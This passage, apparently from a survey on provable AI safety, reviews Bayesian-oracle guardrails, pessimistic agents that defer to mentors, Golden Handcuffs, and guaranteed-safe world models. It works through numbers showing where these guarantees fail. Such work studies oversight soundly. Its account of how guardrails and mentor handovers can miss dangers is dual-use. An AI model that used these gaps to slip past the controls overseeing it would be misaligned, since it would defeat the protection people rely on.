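$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both are small but says neither can be computed directly in practice.

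The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In an example with a mental-health chatbot, the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But one network's errors are often far from independent. If one Predictor in a million generally fails to recognize gradual manipulation, that alone could make the share about one in a million.

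The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, not by what would really happen, so it doesn't count hazards that the data don't reveal or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Small risks can also add up over many answers. If each of 10,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.001 and the increases simply add, the odds grow 22,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes 2.2%. The paper therefore treats the safety of the whole series of answers as a separate assumption.

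As of July 2026, the programme's case was theoretical, and the paper left empirical tests of epistemic caution to future work. It proposes looking for counterexamples by training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

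*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the guardrail base its decision on the upper end of a range of probabilities. If the range is 0.1% to 8% and the limit is 1%, the system would not simply approve the action, even if its best single estimate were 0.5%. This approach helps only if the range contains the true risk.

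### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies similar caution to an agent's own planning. The agent collects its most probable world models until they cover a share $\beta$ of the posterior, then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It sometimes lets a trusted mentor act instead, with a probability that falls towards zero over time, and its performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

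The safety proof does not need a description of the disaster to be avoided. For any event $E$ that has never happened, consider a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, this model fits the data exactly as well as the truth, so no evidence can lower its weight relative to the truth. If the agent keeps it among the models it considers, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or defers to the mentor. If the disaster model has prior weight $w_E$, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

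$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. The agent must never discard the relevant model, but it does not need accurate probabilities for disasters. However, a practical approximation may not contain that model in the first place. Five networks trained as an ensemble on uneventful data could all predict that $E$ is harmless, and planning for the worst of their predictions would then provide no protection.

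The proof also requires that the agent's set of models include the true world and that the mentor avoid the disaster. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computationally tractable only when the set of models is very simple. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a related agent that imitates a person pessimistically and asks for help when unsure. The paper summarizes this agent's rule as "Don't do anything I might never do".

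*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the search for the worst model with the possibility of a large loss. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, a novel plan could lose the agent far more than it could gain. If the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

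Suppose $L$ is 1,000 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1. A 0.3% chance of a permanent loss gives a value of 0.997 − 3, or about −2, so the mentor takes over. At 0.1% the value is about 0, and the agent continues. A small error in a small probability can therefore change whether the agent or the mentor is in control. Comparing the estimate with observed frequencies can't detect that error, because the loss of 1,000 never really happens and any positive probability would look too high. A network trained to match those frequencies might learn to ignore the loss even in novel situations, which would remove the protection.

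Pessimism reduces an agent's reward when the world is fairly safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested this on a gambling task where a high-reward option may hide a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents whose prior badly underestimated the danger often ended in catastrophe. An agent that considered both a safe and a risky world, and planned for whichever was worse, avoided catastrophe without needing a probability for each. In a relatively safe setting, it earned substantially less than the Bayesian agents.

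### How a small average error can grow

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculated how much of such a guarantee survives when a learned predictor replaces the exact posterior. Suppose training limits the predictor's average error, measured by KL divergence, to $\eta$. The limit for one particular world and a new policy can be larger by a factor of up to

$$\frac{\kappa}{w}$$

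where $w$ is the world's prior weight and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the data-collecting policy reach any situation. For a world with a weight of one in 1,000 and a situation that the new policy reaches 100 times as often, the factor is 100,000. The two kinds of rarity multiply only if earlier observations have already revealed which world the system is in. Suwandi proves that errors of this order do occur in infinitely many possible worlds, so a better proof could not remove the problem in general.

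The error in a plan's predicted value has a milder limit, which is the probability of reaching a situation whose ratio exceeds some number $c$, plus $\sqrt{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta/2}$. With returns between 0 and 1, a 2% chance of reaching such a situation, $c = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the limit is 0.08. That may be good enough for comparing ordinary plans, but it cannot show that the risk of a catastrophe is below one in a million.

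For agents like Golden Handcuffs, Suwandi derives a more cautious trigger that never misses a handover the exact predictor would have triggered. However, the bound on the error after a given history is inversely proportional to that history's probability in training, so the trigger is hardest to set after unusual events, when a handover matters most.

### Proofs about a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. A verifier checks the system's behaviour in a world model against a specification of what counts as safe, so the guarantee applies to the model. As with conformal coverage under a new policy, the true probability of harm can differ from the probability in the model by up to the total variation distance between the model's predictions and reality. If that distance is 0.01 over the whole deployment,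 a proof that harm has a probability of one in a million in the model guarantees only that the real probability is at most about 1%.

The world model is probably the weakest premise, because a computer can check the proof but not whether the model includes everything relevant. If the model treats two actions as one, as in Carey's example, a valid proof about it could still permit the bad action.

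Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the model overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. If a crane's load can swing 1.5 m and the model allows for 2 m, a proof of safety based on the model still holds. The model doesn't need exact probabilities, but its range has to contain the real outcome in every situation the system may reach. If the range contained the outcome only 90% of the time on average, the verifier could approve a plan that depends on the other 10% of cases.

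Even sympathetic researchers consider such models difficult to build. In their 2024 paper on the Bayesian oracle, Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether the programme can be realized. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the programme among its priorities but says that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduces. If the error is measured on data from one policy, it may be larger in situations that another policy reaches.

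Testing has to address the total risk over a deployment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. A system that is 99.99% safe at every step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps. Testers also never observe the true probability at each step, only whether a catastrophe happened.

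To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that a risk is below one in a million, engineers need about 3 million independent trials without a failure. If they know that all the danger lies in 0.1% of situations, they can test only those. The risk there has to be below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show. An adversarial search can help find dangerous situations that engineers have overlooked, but if it finds none, a more capable planner might still find some.
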